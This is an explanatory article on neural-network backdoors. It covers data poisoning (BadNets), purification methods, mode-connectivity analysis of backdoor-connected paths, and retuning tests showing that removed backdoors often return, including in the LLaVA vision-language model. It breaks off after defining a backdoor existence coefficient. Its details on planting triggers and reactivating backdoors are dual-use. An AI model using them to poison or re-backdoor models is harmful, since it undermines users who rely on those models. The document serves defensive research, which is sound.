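# Backdoor-connected paths: mode connectivity and the removal of backdoors from neural networks

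## Backdoors, purification and paths between trained networks

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. On every other input, the network works as its user expects. To remove a backdoor from a trained network, a defender has to change its weights, the numbers set during training. Whether the removal worked therefore depends partly on where the weights end up. Some researchers investigate this through mode connectivity, the study of models along a path between two trained networks.

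### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the basic backdoor attack in *BadNets*. They considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and tests it on held-out data before accepting it, so the attacker's network has to pass that test. Their simplest experiment used a network that read handwritten digits. They copied a random fraction of the training images, added a small patch of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy (which is dark in all the ordinary images), gave the copies a false label of the attacker's choosing, and added them to the training set. They then trained a standard network on this set without changing its architecture. The network therefore had two patterns to learn, that a digit's shape indicates its class and that a bright patch in the corner indicates the attacker's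 class.

BadNets tested a backdoor triggered by a single bright pixel on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, so a user who tested only on those images would see nothing wrong. On images with the trigger, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In a similar attack on street signs, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

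Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when an unsuspecting user retrains the network for a new task, recognizing Swedish road signs. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, while a retrained network without a backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. This was an early indication that a backdoor can survive retraining, but it is a weak test because the user retrained only the last layers.

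The false label is the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) defines the poisoning rate as the ratio of altered examples to all the training data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The result is measured by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, computes ASR only on test inputs whose true class is not the target class, since a correct answer on a target-class input would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted a patch backdoor in ResNet-18, a common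 image classifier, by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model had a clean accuracy of 94.04% and an ASR of 99.99%.

Backdoor error is one minus the attack success rate, so it is high when the backdoor fails. A model with high backdoor error may still misclassify triggered inputs, by assigning them to a class that is neither the original nor the attacker's target. For that reason, *BackdoorBench* also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class.

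### Families of purification

Purification means changing a trained model's weights to remove a backdoor. The defender usually has a small clean dataset, too small to train a new model from scratch, and does not know the trigger. The methods fall into four rough families:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on clean data, often with a modified training rule, so that the weights drift away from the backdoor.
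- Pruning removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor and then uses the clean data to recover lost accuracy.
- Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that acts like the trigger, then trains the model to give correct labels when that pattern is present.
- Adversarial unlearning alternates between finding the input changes that most disturb the model and training the model to answer correctly despite them.

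The boundaries between types of defence are loose. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) counts a method called I-BAU as adversarial unlearning, while Min and colleagues list it under fine-tuning. According to the survey, unlearning works mainly on backdoors that act through the model's parameters. An attacker can instead build a backdoor into the architecture, where fine-tuning has little gradient to use. Paths between sets of weights are likewise a tool for removing backdoors that act through the parameters.

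Researchers usually judge all four families of defence by the attack success rate of the finished model. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that most defences address only outputs and lack a principled account of how the parameters encode the backdoor. Two purified models can have the same low attack success rate but very different weights. Telling them apart requires a way to describe where a model's weights lie relative to those of other models.

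### Weights as points, loss as height

ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights. Listed in a fixed order, the weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and any other setting of the weights is another point. Each point has a loss, which is the average penalty for the model's wrong or unsure predictions on some dataset. If loss is treated as height, the space becomes a landscape, and training moves downhill from a random starting point.

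A basin is a low region of the loss landscape in which the loss stays low along the straight line between any two models. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) formally defines it as a convex set of weights, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The loss at these points differs from the set's average by no more than a small ε in expectation, and just beyond the set's edge the loss is on average at least 2ε above that average. The paper requires straight lines because, if curved paths of low loss also counted, nearly all trained networks might belong to one basin, and the term would not distinguish between them.

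To test whether two networks with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ share a basin, one evaluates the networks on the line between them, $(1-t)\,w_0 + t\,w_1$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. Every weight in such a network is a weighted average of the two originals, and nobody has trained it. The barrier is the height of the worst point on the line above the average height of its ends:

$$\max_{t\in[0,1]} L\big((1-t)\,w_0 + t\,w_1\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(w_0)+L(w_1)\big)$$

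*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and notes that the peak usually lies near the midpoint. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses error instead of loss, checks 30 evenly spaced points, and treats a rise of under 2% as no barrier.

The formula applies only when the two ends have about the same error, a condition that Kiss and colleagues state. If the error climbs steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the formula gives one half even though the curve has no hump. Backdoor error behaves much like this between a backdoored model and a purified one, so the whole curve is more informative there than the single number.

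### Curved paths between separately trained networks

Low-dimensional plots of the loss landscape had suggested that separately trained networks sit in isolated basins, and the error along straight lines between them seemed to confirm this. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Halfway between two trained VGG-16 networks, an older image classifier design, test error reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two more modern architectures, the highest error on the line was 80% and 66%.

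They then showed that a route around the hill exists and that it can be very simple. One form they used is the quadratic Bezier curve:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two trained networks, which stay fixed. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the coefficient of $w_1$ falls from 1 to 0 and that of $w_2$ rises from 0 to 1. The middle term contains $\theta$, a third complete set of weights, which bends the curve. Its coefficient is zero at both ends, so the curve starts at $w_1$ and ends at $w_2$ whatever $\theta$ is. At $t=\tfrac12$ the network on the curve is one quarter $w_1$, one half $\theta$ and one quarter $w_2$. If $\theta$ is the midpoint of $w_1$ and $w_2$, the curve is the straight line between them.

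To find a good curve, one trains $\theta$. Each step draws a random $t$, builds the network $\phi_\theta(t)$, computes its loss on some training data, and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower that loss. Repeating this many times minimises the average loss over all values of $t$. Garipov and colleagues found that training loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting curves. Paths made of two straight segments with one bend worked as well.

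Networks along such a curve differ in which images they get wrong, even though their overall accuracy hardly changes. Combining the predictions of one end with those of a network at $t = 0.4$ or beyond gave an error as low as combining those of the two separately trained ends.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same conclusion with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, moved each intermediate network downhill in loss at right angles to the chain, and added more wherever the loss between neighbours was still too high. For deep architectures, the test error along the path rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100. Larger barriers remained for small, shallow networks. They interpreted the results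 to mean that good solutions form a single connected region of low loss, but did not prove it. They thought the likely reason was that a network with more neurons than it needs can rearrange some of them while the others compensate.

This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained network with low loss. For a long time, almost all the evidence came from image classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) have since found low-loss paths between separately trained image generators and between separately trained models that match images to captions, though they had to move the layers in an order suited to each architecture.

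### When the straight line is enough

Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the straight line between two networks has no barrier. Frankle and colleagues asked how much training two networks must share for this to hold. They trained one network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When the copies were made at the very start, error along the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a tiny digit-recognition network. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of ordinary photographs, needed 20%. Late copies have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 networks with every copy trained for the full length, and the result was the same.

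Neyshabur and colleagues found the same for fine-tuning. They took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on a new task, such as sketches or chest X-rays. There was no barrier between the two resulting networks. There was a barrier between networks trained on the new task from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights. It seems the two networks need to share a starting point that training has already shaped. On a clip-art task, the two fine-tuned networks were also much closer together (a distance of 178) than the two trained from scratch (822).

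A purified model also starts from trained weights, those of the backdoored model. Loss on clean data will therefore probably stay low along the straight line between the two models, at least when the purification is mild. Neither group tested pruning or aggressive fine-tuning, so this needs to be checked in each case.

Current work explains the remaining barriers mostly through symmetry. Very different weights can compute the same function, for instance when two networks hold the same neurons in a different order, and averaging them weight by weight then mixes neurons that do different jobs. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that straight lines between raw weights typically fail but often succeed once one accounts for such symmetries. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) adds a kind of symmetry that depends on the data. Real inputs are only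 a small part of all possible inputs, so two settings of the weights can agree closely on everything the network normally encounters and differ substantially on other inputs. The paper is not about backdoors, but triggered images are plausibly among those other inputs, since the corner patch in the digit experiment lit up pixels that are dark in all the ordinary images.

### One path, two heights

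A path through weight space defines a sequence of networks, and the loss of each network depends on the dataset used to measure it. The same path therefore has one loss profile on clean inputs and another on triggered inputs. A defender who has only clean data can measure only the first.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, measured clean error and backdoor error along paths between backdoored networks. They trained two VGG networks on the same poisoned version of CIFAR-10, with a patch in the bottom right corner of 10% of the images, and joined them by a Bezier curve trained only on clean images. At the two ends, the clean error was 15% and 13%, and the backdoor error was 0.07% and 2%, so the backdoor almost always worked. One tenth of the way along a curve trained on 2,500 clean images, the backdoor error was about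 99%, so the backdoor had almost stopped working, while the clean error had changed little, to 12%.

Min and colleagues measure backdoor error along the straight line from a backdoored model to its purified version, and call this line the backdoor-connected path. Clean loss can stay low along the whole line even though the backdoor works in the backdoored model and fails in the purified one.

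## Tracing the path from a backdoored model to its purified version

To draw a backdoor-connected path, one needs the weights of the backdoored model, the weights of its purified version, and test images that carry the attacker's trigger. No training is involved. Min and colleagues write $W_0$ for the backdoored weights and $W_1$ for the purified ones, and measure

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \mathcal{E}\big((1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1;\; D\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

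where $\mathcal{E}$ is the test error on a dataset $D$. If $D$ holds triggered images labelled with the attacker's target class, this is the backdoor error. In practice the measurement goes as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for $t$, including 0 and 1.
2. At each $t$, blend every weight of the two models in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$, and load the result into the network.
3. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its stored statistics for the blended weights.
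4. Run the triggered test images through the network, leaving out those whose true class is the target class, and record one minus the share that the network assigns to the target.
5. Run the ordinary test images through the same network and plot clean accuracy beside backdoor error.

A coarse grid can be enough to find a hump in the middle of a line. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024), a study of how trained networks connect to one another, uses 11 evenly spaced points. But backdoor error tends to jump, and 11 points locate a jump only to within 0.1, so it makes sense to add points around it.

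The clean curve is a control. A network that no longer works at all rarely outputs the attacker's chosen label, so its backdoor error is usually high too. High backdoor error at some $t$ therefore only shows that the backdoor is inactive if the network still classifies ordinary images well there.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can use a reconstructed one in step 4, but the curve then describes the reconstructed trigger, which may work at different points on the line than the real one.

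### Batch normalisation at the intermediate points

Many image classifiers, including the ResNets, contain batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes the output $x$ of one channel (one of the filters in the layer before it) and replaces it with

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$ like any other weights, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's output. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images. At test time, it uses running averages stored during training. A blended network has no stored averages of its own. One can blend those of the two end networks, but the result may not match the mean and standard deviation of the blended network's channel outputs.

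Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, worked out how large the mismatch can be. In the first layer, before any nonlinearity, a channel of the midpoint network outputs the average of what the same channel outputs in the two end networks. If both outputs have variance $V$ and their correlation is $r$, the average has variance

$$\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 r\right) V.$$

Jordan and colleagues studied networks trained separately from different random starts, after reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Matched channels typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so the midpoint network lost 30% of the variance in the first layer alone. The losses compound with depth, and in the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks the variance had fallen more than tenfold, which leaves those layers with nearly the same output for every image. Batch normalisation with stored averages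 doesn't correct this, because at test time it only applies a fixed rescaling and shift.

Recomputing the averages corrects much of this. One passes data through the blended network with its batch normalisation layers in training mode, which updates the averages but not the weights. For the midpoint of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a correction equivalent to this reset raised accuracy from below 1% to 53.2%. For two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a slightly broader correction raised it from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the endpoints' 95.5%. Jordan and colleagues found that about 5,000 examples were enough. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* passes the entire training set through every interpolated model, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which generates network weights, recalibrates the statistics on the target data. Networks with layer normalisation are affected much less,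 probably because those layers normalise afresh at test time.

Variance collapse should be far milder on a backdoor-connected path. A purified model usually comes from a short round of fine-tuning, so most of its channels probably still respond much as they did in the backdoored model. If the two models' responses had a correlation of 0.95, the first layer of the midpoint would lose only 2.5% of its variance. Min and colleagues do not mention recomputing the statistics, yet their clean error stays almost flat along the line, which would be surprising if the variance had collapsed.

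Recomputing the normalization statistics can move the point at which the backdoor returns, so I would not treat it as optional. If a pruning method sets one channel's weights to zero, that channel has $1-t$ times its original weights on the line back to the backdoored model. With the backdoored model's old $\sigma$, its contribution shrinks in the same proportion. A recomputed $\sigma$ shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it restores the channel to full strength at every $t$ below 1. If the channel carried the backdoor, the curves with old and recomputed statistics could look completely different. (Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead avoids this.) The backdoored model also collected its stored averages on a training set that included poisoned images, so recomputing them on clean images might alter the backdoor slightly. I would therefore recompute the statistics at $t=0$ and $t=1$ as well,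 and check that both ends behave as they did originally.

### A classifier with two weights

A linear classifier is small enough to work out the whole path by hand. It receives a clean feature $x$, which is $+1$ for the positive class and $-1$ for the negative class, and a second feature $z$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. It computes the score

$$s = w_c\,x + w_b\,z$$

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The attacker's target is the positive class. With $w_c = 2$, a negative input with the trigger scores $-2 + w_b$, so the backdoor works when $w_b$ exceeds 2.

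Let the backdoored model have $w_b = 6$, a weakly purified model 1.5, and a strongly purified one $-10$. All three have $w_c = 2$ and classify every ordinary input correctly, as does every model on the lines between them. Both purified models have an attack success rate of zero. The scores of a triggered negative input along the two lines are:

| $t$ | Line to the weakly purified model | Line to the strongly purified model |
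|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | −2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | −5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −8.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −12.0 |

The backdoor works when the score is above zero, which requires a trigger weight above 2. On the line to the weakly purified model, the trigger weight is $6 - 4.5t$, so the backdoor works when $t$ is below 0.89. On the line to the strongly purified model, the weight is $6 - 16t$, and the backdoor works only when $t$ is below 0.25. Restoring the backdoor therefore takes a move of about 11% of the way back from the weakly purified model, compared with about 75% from the strongly purified one.

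In both cases the backdoor stops working once $w_b$ has moved 4 units from its starting value. Purification then went 0.5 units further for the weak model and 12 units further for the strong one. Since $t$ is a fraction of the line's length, comparing distances on lines of different lengths requires multiplying each $t$ by the length of its line.

The strongly purified model also has a defect that the attack success rate does not detect. A positive input with the trigger scores $2 - 10 = -8$, so the model classifies it as negative. The trigger still controls the prediction, but in the opposite direction. The attack success rate excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, so detecting this defect requires measuring robust accuracy on triggered inputs of both classes.

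If the defender trained this classifier on triggered inputs from both classes with their correct labels, $w_b$ would have to end between $-2$ and 2. The backdoor would then always return before $t$ fell back to 0.5. A deep network can keep the backdoor out below $t = 0.5$ without overshooting, because the weights of its successive layers multiply. Suppose the trigger's effect is the product of three equal weights, the product starts at 6, and purification brings all three weights to zero. Along the line the product is $6(1-t)^3$, which exceeds 2 only below $t = 0.31$. With a single weight going from 6 to zero, the threshold would be 0.67, even though the two purified models treat every input identically.

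### The measurements on image classifiers

Min and colleagues studied paths because of a puzzle about exact purification, an idealised defence in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels. In their version, the defender adds the trigger to 10% of the fine-tuning images, leaves the labels alone, and trains for 20 epochs (passes through the set). No real defender could do this, but it serves as a reference for good purification. Models purified this way resisted brief retraining on triggered images far better than models purified by ordinary methods, even though all of them had low attack success rates before the retraining.

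They planted backdoors with four attacks:

- BadNet puts a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch in the lower right corner of an image.
- Blended mixes random noise into the whole image.
- SSBA adds a faint pattern that is different for each image.
- LC, the label-consistent attack, poisons images without giving them false labels.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and left out the LC attack because it didn't reliably plant a backdoor. The default poisoning rate was 5% of the training images, and other runs used 1% and 10%. All results are averages over three random seeds.

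Besides exact purification, the experiments covered five methods that don't need the real trigger. ANP prunes neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean data in different ways. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger, so it resembles exact purification with an imitation trigger.

Exact purification doesn't stand out when judged by its final models. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 5% poisoning, it lowered the average attack success rate over the four attacks from 99.09% to 1.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 93.52%. FST did slightly better on both measures, with an average attack success rate of 0.66% and clean accuracy of around 94%.

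The paths, however, differ considerably. On the line between the backdoored model and the exactly purified one, the attack success rate stays at or below 2% for most of the way, and the backdoor error stays high until $t$ falls below about 0.2, where more than 80% of each blended weight comes from the backdoored model. With the ordinary methods, including BTI-DBF, the attack success rate rises above 20% once $t$ is below 0.5. Min and colleagues take BTI-DBF's result as a sign that its reconstructed triggers miss part of the backdoor. Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization, produces a curve close to that of exact purification.

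The 20% should be read with care because the main curves average over the attacks. An average of 25% over four attacks could mean that every backdoor works a quarter of the time, or that one always works and the others never do. Averaging several sudden jumps at different values of $t$ also produces what looks like a gradual slope. Min and colleagues also plot each attack separately, and those are the plots to use for judging a particular backdoor.

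The strength of the trigger matters too. In the experiments with the Blended attack, the noise was mixed in at a ratio of 0.1 during training but 0.2 at test time. In the two-weight classifier, doubling the trigger's strength would mean setting $z = 2$, and the backdoor would work whenever $w_b$ exceeded 1. It would then work on the weakly purified model at $t=1$, where $w_b$ is 1.5, without any change to the model's weights. Measuring a path with one trigger strength therefore doesn't show where the backdoor returns at another.

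Min and colleagues also measured clean error along the straight lines from backdoored to purified models, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. They found almost no barrier, so at least in this setting, clean performance stays good all the way from the backdoored model to the purified one.

Finally, in the same setting, they interpolated linearly between the exactly purified model and the models from the other methods. Backdoor error stayed high throughout, so blending two purified models did not bring the backdoor back.

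### Whether the two models lie in separate basins

Min and colleagues interpret the jump in backdoor error as a barrier. They see this barrier between backdoored and purified models but not between purified models, so they conclude that the two groups lie in "two distinct loss basins" joined by the backdoor-connected path. I think this conclusion overinterprets the curves.

Min and colleagues follow the method of Frankle and colleagues, who compared networks with similar error. The barrier formula requires this similarity, but here one endpoint has a backdoor error near 0 and the other near 1, so the formula gives about one half whatever happens between them. With the average attack success rates above, the barrier must lie between 0.489 and 0.502 for exact purification and between 0.492 and 0.499 for FST. The two barriers are nearly equal, even though the two paths are quite different.

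*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), which examines whether connected networks rely on the same input features, defines connectivity for two minimisers of the loss on one dataset. A backdoored model and a purified one don't both minimise the loss on a dataset of triggered images, because one of them gets most of the images wrong whichever labels are used.

Jordan and colleagues allow for unequal end losses by subtracting their weighted average from the loss at each $t$. The barrier is then the greatest height of the loss curve above a straight line drawn between its ends. A steady climb from 0 to 1 has no barrier under this definition, but a sudden jump has one whose size depends on where the jump occurs. For the two-weight classifier, the barrier in backdoor error is 0.11 on the line to the weakly purified model and 0.75 on the line to the strongly purified one. These values differ because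 the error rises earlier on the second line, so they aren't evidence of a peak in error between two low-error models.

The two-weight classifier has no such hill. If it is trained with logistic loss, the standard loss for this kind of classifier, the loss is a convex function of the weights for any fixed set of labelled examples, so it can't have two separate basins. The classifier's backdoor error still jumps from 0 to 1 along both lines, as in the experiments. Such a jump can therefore occur without a second basin, because error depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls.

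Evidence for two basins would require a single loss that is low at both ends of the line and high somewhere between them. Both models do well on ordinary images, but clean error is almost flat along the line. Loss on triggered images is low at only one end, the backdoored model if the images have the attacker's labels and the purified model if they have the correct ones. The two models may each lie in a basin, but of different losses.

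The lines between purified models are also weaker evidence of a shared basin than they seem. A ten-class network that guessed at random would have a backdoor error of about 90%, and so would many blends of unrelated networks that no longer classify anything properly. Neyshabur and colleagues require the loss to rise just outside a basin, but the purified models' backdoor error is already near its maximum and has little room to rise. Still, the purified models quite likely share a basin in the ordinary sense, since they all come from the same backdoored model by modest changes. A better test would measure accuracy along the lines between them, both on clean images and on triggered images with correct labels. Even then, Neyshabur and colleagues' definition covers a whole region of weight space, and a few lines sample very little of it.

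The most useful finding does not depend on the claim about basins. Two purified models can have equally low attack success rates and similar clean accuracy, while one regains its backdoor about halfway back to the backdoored model and the other only near the end. Measuring the attack success rate only at $t=1$, rather than along the path, would miss this difference. But the line is a single direction in a space with millions of dimensions, and retraining can change the model along any of them. Direct tests are needed to determine whether a backdoor that returns later on the path is also harder to bring back by retraining.

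## Testing whether a removed backdoor comes back

The most direct way to test whether a purified model still holds its backdoor is to try to bring it back. Min and colleagues call a purified model's resistance to such attempts post-purification robustness. In their main test, the retuning test, they briefly fine-tune a purified model on data that includes a few triggered images with the attacker's label, then measure the attack success rate again.

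The test requires the model's weights and the real trigger, so it suits researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. A defender who receives a suspicious model usually doesn't have the trigger, but can use published results to choose a purification method. The test also resembles ordinary use, since people often fine-tune purified models for their own tasks, using data that may contain poisoned examples.

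### The retuning test and its control

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker alters 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The retuning set has 1,000 images, and the number carrying the trigger is one for the Blended attack, two for LC, five for BadNet and ten for SSBA. Even ten is only 0.4% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The rest are clean images, which keep the model's ordinary accuracy from falling. Retuning lasts five epochs, so it uses each triggered image five times. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Min and colleagues used between 10 and 35 triggered images, and for Tiny-ImageNet they doubled the size of the retuning set.

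The number of triggered images has to be small because any network will learn a backdoor if it sees enough of them. According to Min and colleagues, ten BadNet images would significantly raise the attack success rate of a model that never had a backdoor. The test therefore works only in a narrow range, where there are enough triggered images to revive an old backdoor but too few to teach a new one. This range depends on the trigger. To check a given number, one retunes a never-backdoored model on the same images. Without this control, a high attack success rate after retuning could mean either that the old backdoor returned or that the network learned a new one.

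The table below gives attack success rates after retuning, in percent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Before retuning, the rate was below 6% for every model in the table on every attack.

| Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
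| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |

Min and colleagues report that ANP and FST, which had the best results before retuning, regained about 82% and 85% attack success on average. This recovery is not visible in clean accuracy. When the FST model for BadNet was retuned, its clean accuracy went from 93.89% to 93.92%, while its attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 100%.

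Some results were exceptions to these averages. On ResNet-50, the BadNet backdoor returned to only 17.9% after I-BAU, and the LC backdoor to 18.0% after FT-SAM. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the images, ANP's Blended model went from 0.3% to 0.8%, below the 2.8% that the never-backdoored model reached. A method can therefore pass the test on one attack and fail it badly on another, so results from a single attack are weak evidence about the method.

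### A re-test with ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with ten attacks instead of four. Besides BadNets, Blended and SSBA (which they call ISSBA), these included:

- WaNet, which warps the image slightly.
- Refool, which adds what looks like a reflection.
- IAD, whose trigger differs from image to image.
- SIG and Narcissus, which leave the labels of the poisoned images correct.
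- Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which their designers built to evade defences.

They retested ANP and BTI-DBF and added RNP, a second pruning method, and SAU, a form of adversarial unlearning. They used idealised unlearning, which is close to exact purification, as the reference.

The first two columns of figures below are their average attack success rates in percent. Some backdoors still worked before any retuning. ANP, for instance, left the Narcissus backdoor at 97.5%, and BTI-DBF left SIG at 83.3%. The last column therefore averages only over attacks that the method had first brought below 10%.

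| Method | Before retuning | After retuning | After retuning, where the rate was first below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised unlearning | 0.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 (ten attacks) |
| ANP | 17.1 | 51.4 | 34.9 (six attacks) |
| RNP | 27.2 | 53.0 | 34.9 (six attacks) |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5 | 68.3 | 62.6 (five attacks) |
| SAU | 10.8 | 77.7 | 77.4 (seven attacks) |

The correction matters most for the two pruning methods. Leaving out the backdoors they never properly removed lowers their average attack success rate after retuning by about a third. SAU, by contrast, had the lowest attack success rate of the four practical methods before retuning and the highest afterwards, so ranking the methods by the usual measure would have put the least durable one first.

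The ranking doesn't carry over to other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, RNP did best of the four after retuning, at 37.9%, and SAU did worst, at 85.5%. On a set of German traffic signs, with a VGG19 network, RNP did worst, at 73.3%, and SAU came second, at 45.6%. Only idealised unlearning had a low average on every dataset (4.2% and 0.4% on these two). This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, which relies heavily on small images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tried on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

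The two groups also got different results for the same method on the same attack. Both retuned ANP's models with five BadNets images, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Min and colleagues saw the attack success rate return to 100%, while Zhu and colleagues saw it reach only 3.6%. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues pruned more of the network, and perhaps more of the backdoor with it. ANP lowered clean accuracy by almost four points in their experiment, compared with less than half a point in Min and colleagues' experiment. If so, the result of a retuning test depends on the method's settings, and anyone comparing methods should do so at similar clean accuracy.

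The retuning sets may also differ in make-up. Zhu and colleagues give the clean part as 0.02% of the training data, which would be ten images for CIFAR-10, while Min and colleagues used 2%. The 0.02% figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, triggered images made up as much as a third of the set rather than 1% or less, and the test was much closer to planting a new backdoor.

### Reactivation in a vision-language model

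Almost all of these experiments used image classifiers. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. Their backdoors made the model write a fixed phrase whenever the image contained the trigger. They retuned the defended models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples and plotted the attack success rate against the number of examples.

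Models cleaned with two older defences, Fine-Pruning and CLP, regained a high attack success rate after retuning on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The CLP result is weak evidence that a removed backdoor came back, because the trigger still worked 50% to 60% of the time before any retuning. Fine-Pruning had lowered the rate to 0.6% for one attack and 3.7% for the other, so in its models the backdoor did come back. The rate rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify, the method that Yang and colleagues propose. OrthoPurify compares the weight change from the poisoned fine-tuning with the change from a short clean fine-tuning, and subtracts the few directions that appear only in the poisoned one.

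Plotting the whole curve is better than testing at one number of examples, but the upper end of this curve no longer tests for reactivation. The original attack used 300 poisoned examples, 10% of a fine-tuning set of 3,000. Given 500, even a model that never had the backdoor would probably learn it. Yang and colleagues included an undefended model for comparison but not one that was never backdoored, so the curves don't distinguish relearning the backdoor from learning it for the first time.

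They also measured, without any retraining, how much of the weight change along the suspicious directions remained after each defence. The older defences left at least 93% of it and OrthoPurify left at most 17%, measured as a sum of squares. A residue is therefore the more likely explanation for Fine-Pruning's quick relapse.

### Comparing the neurons directly

The backdoor existence coefficient is meant to detect such a residue from the model's internal activity. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), a different group from the one that ran the ten-attack re-test, introduced it in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. Computing it requires three models: the backdoored model (A), its purified version (D, for "defended") and a clean model that never had a backdoor (C).

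To find the neurons that react most to the trigger in each layer of the backdoored model, one compares their activations on images with and without the trigger. One then runs the same triggered images through all three models and records the activations of the neurons at those positions. Zhu, Liang and Wu compare two models using centred kernel alignment. This method measures how similar the activations for different images are within each model, then scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree. A score of 1 means that the patterns match up to an overall scale.

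Two networks can agree to some extent without sharing a backdoor, so the coefficient subtracts the agreement between the clean model and the backdoored one. With $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ for the score between the purified and backdoored models in layer $l$, and $N$ layers, it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

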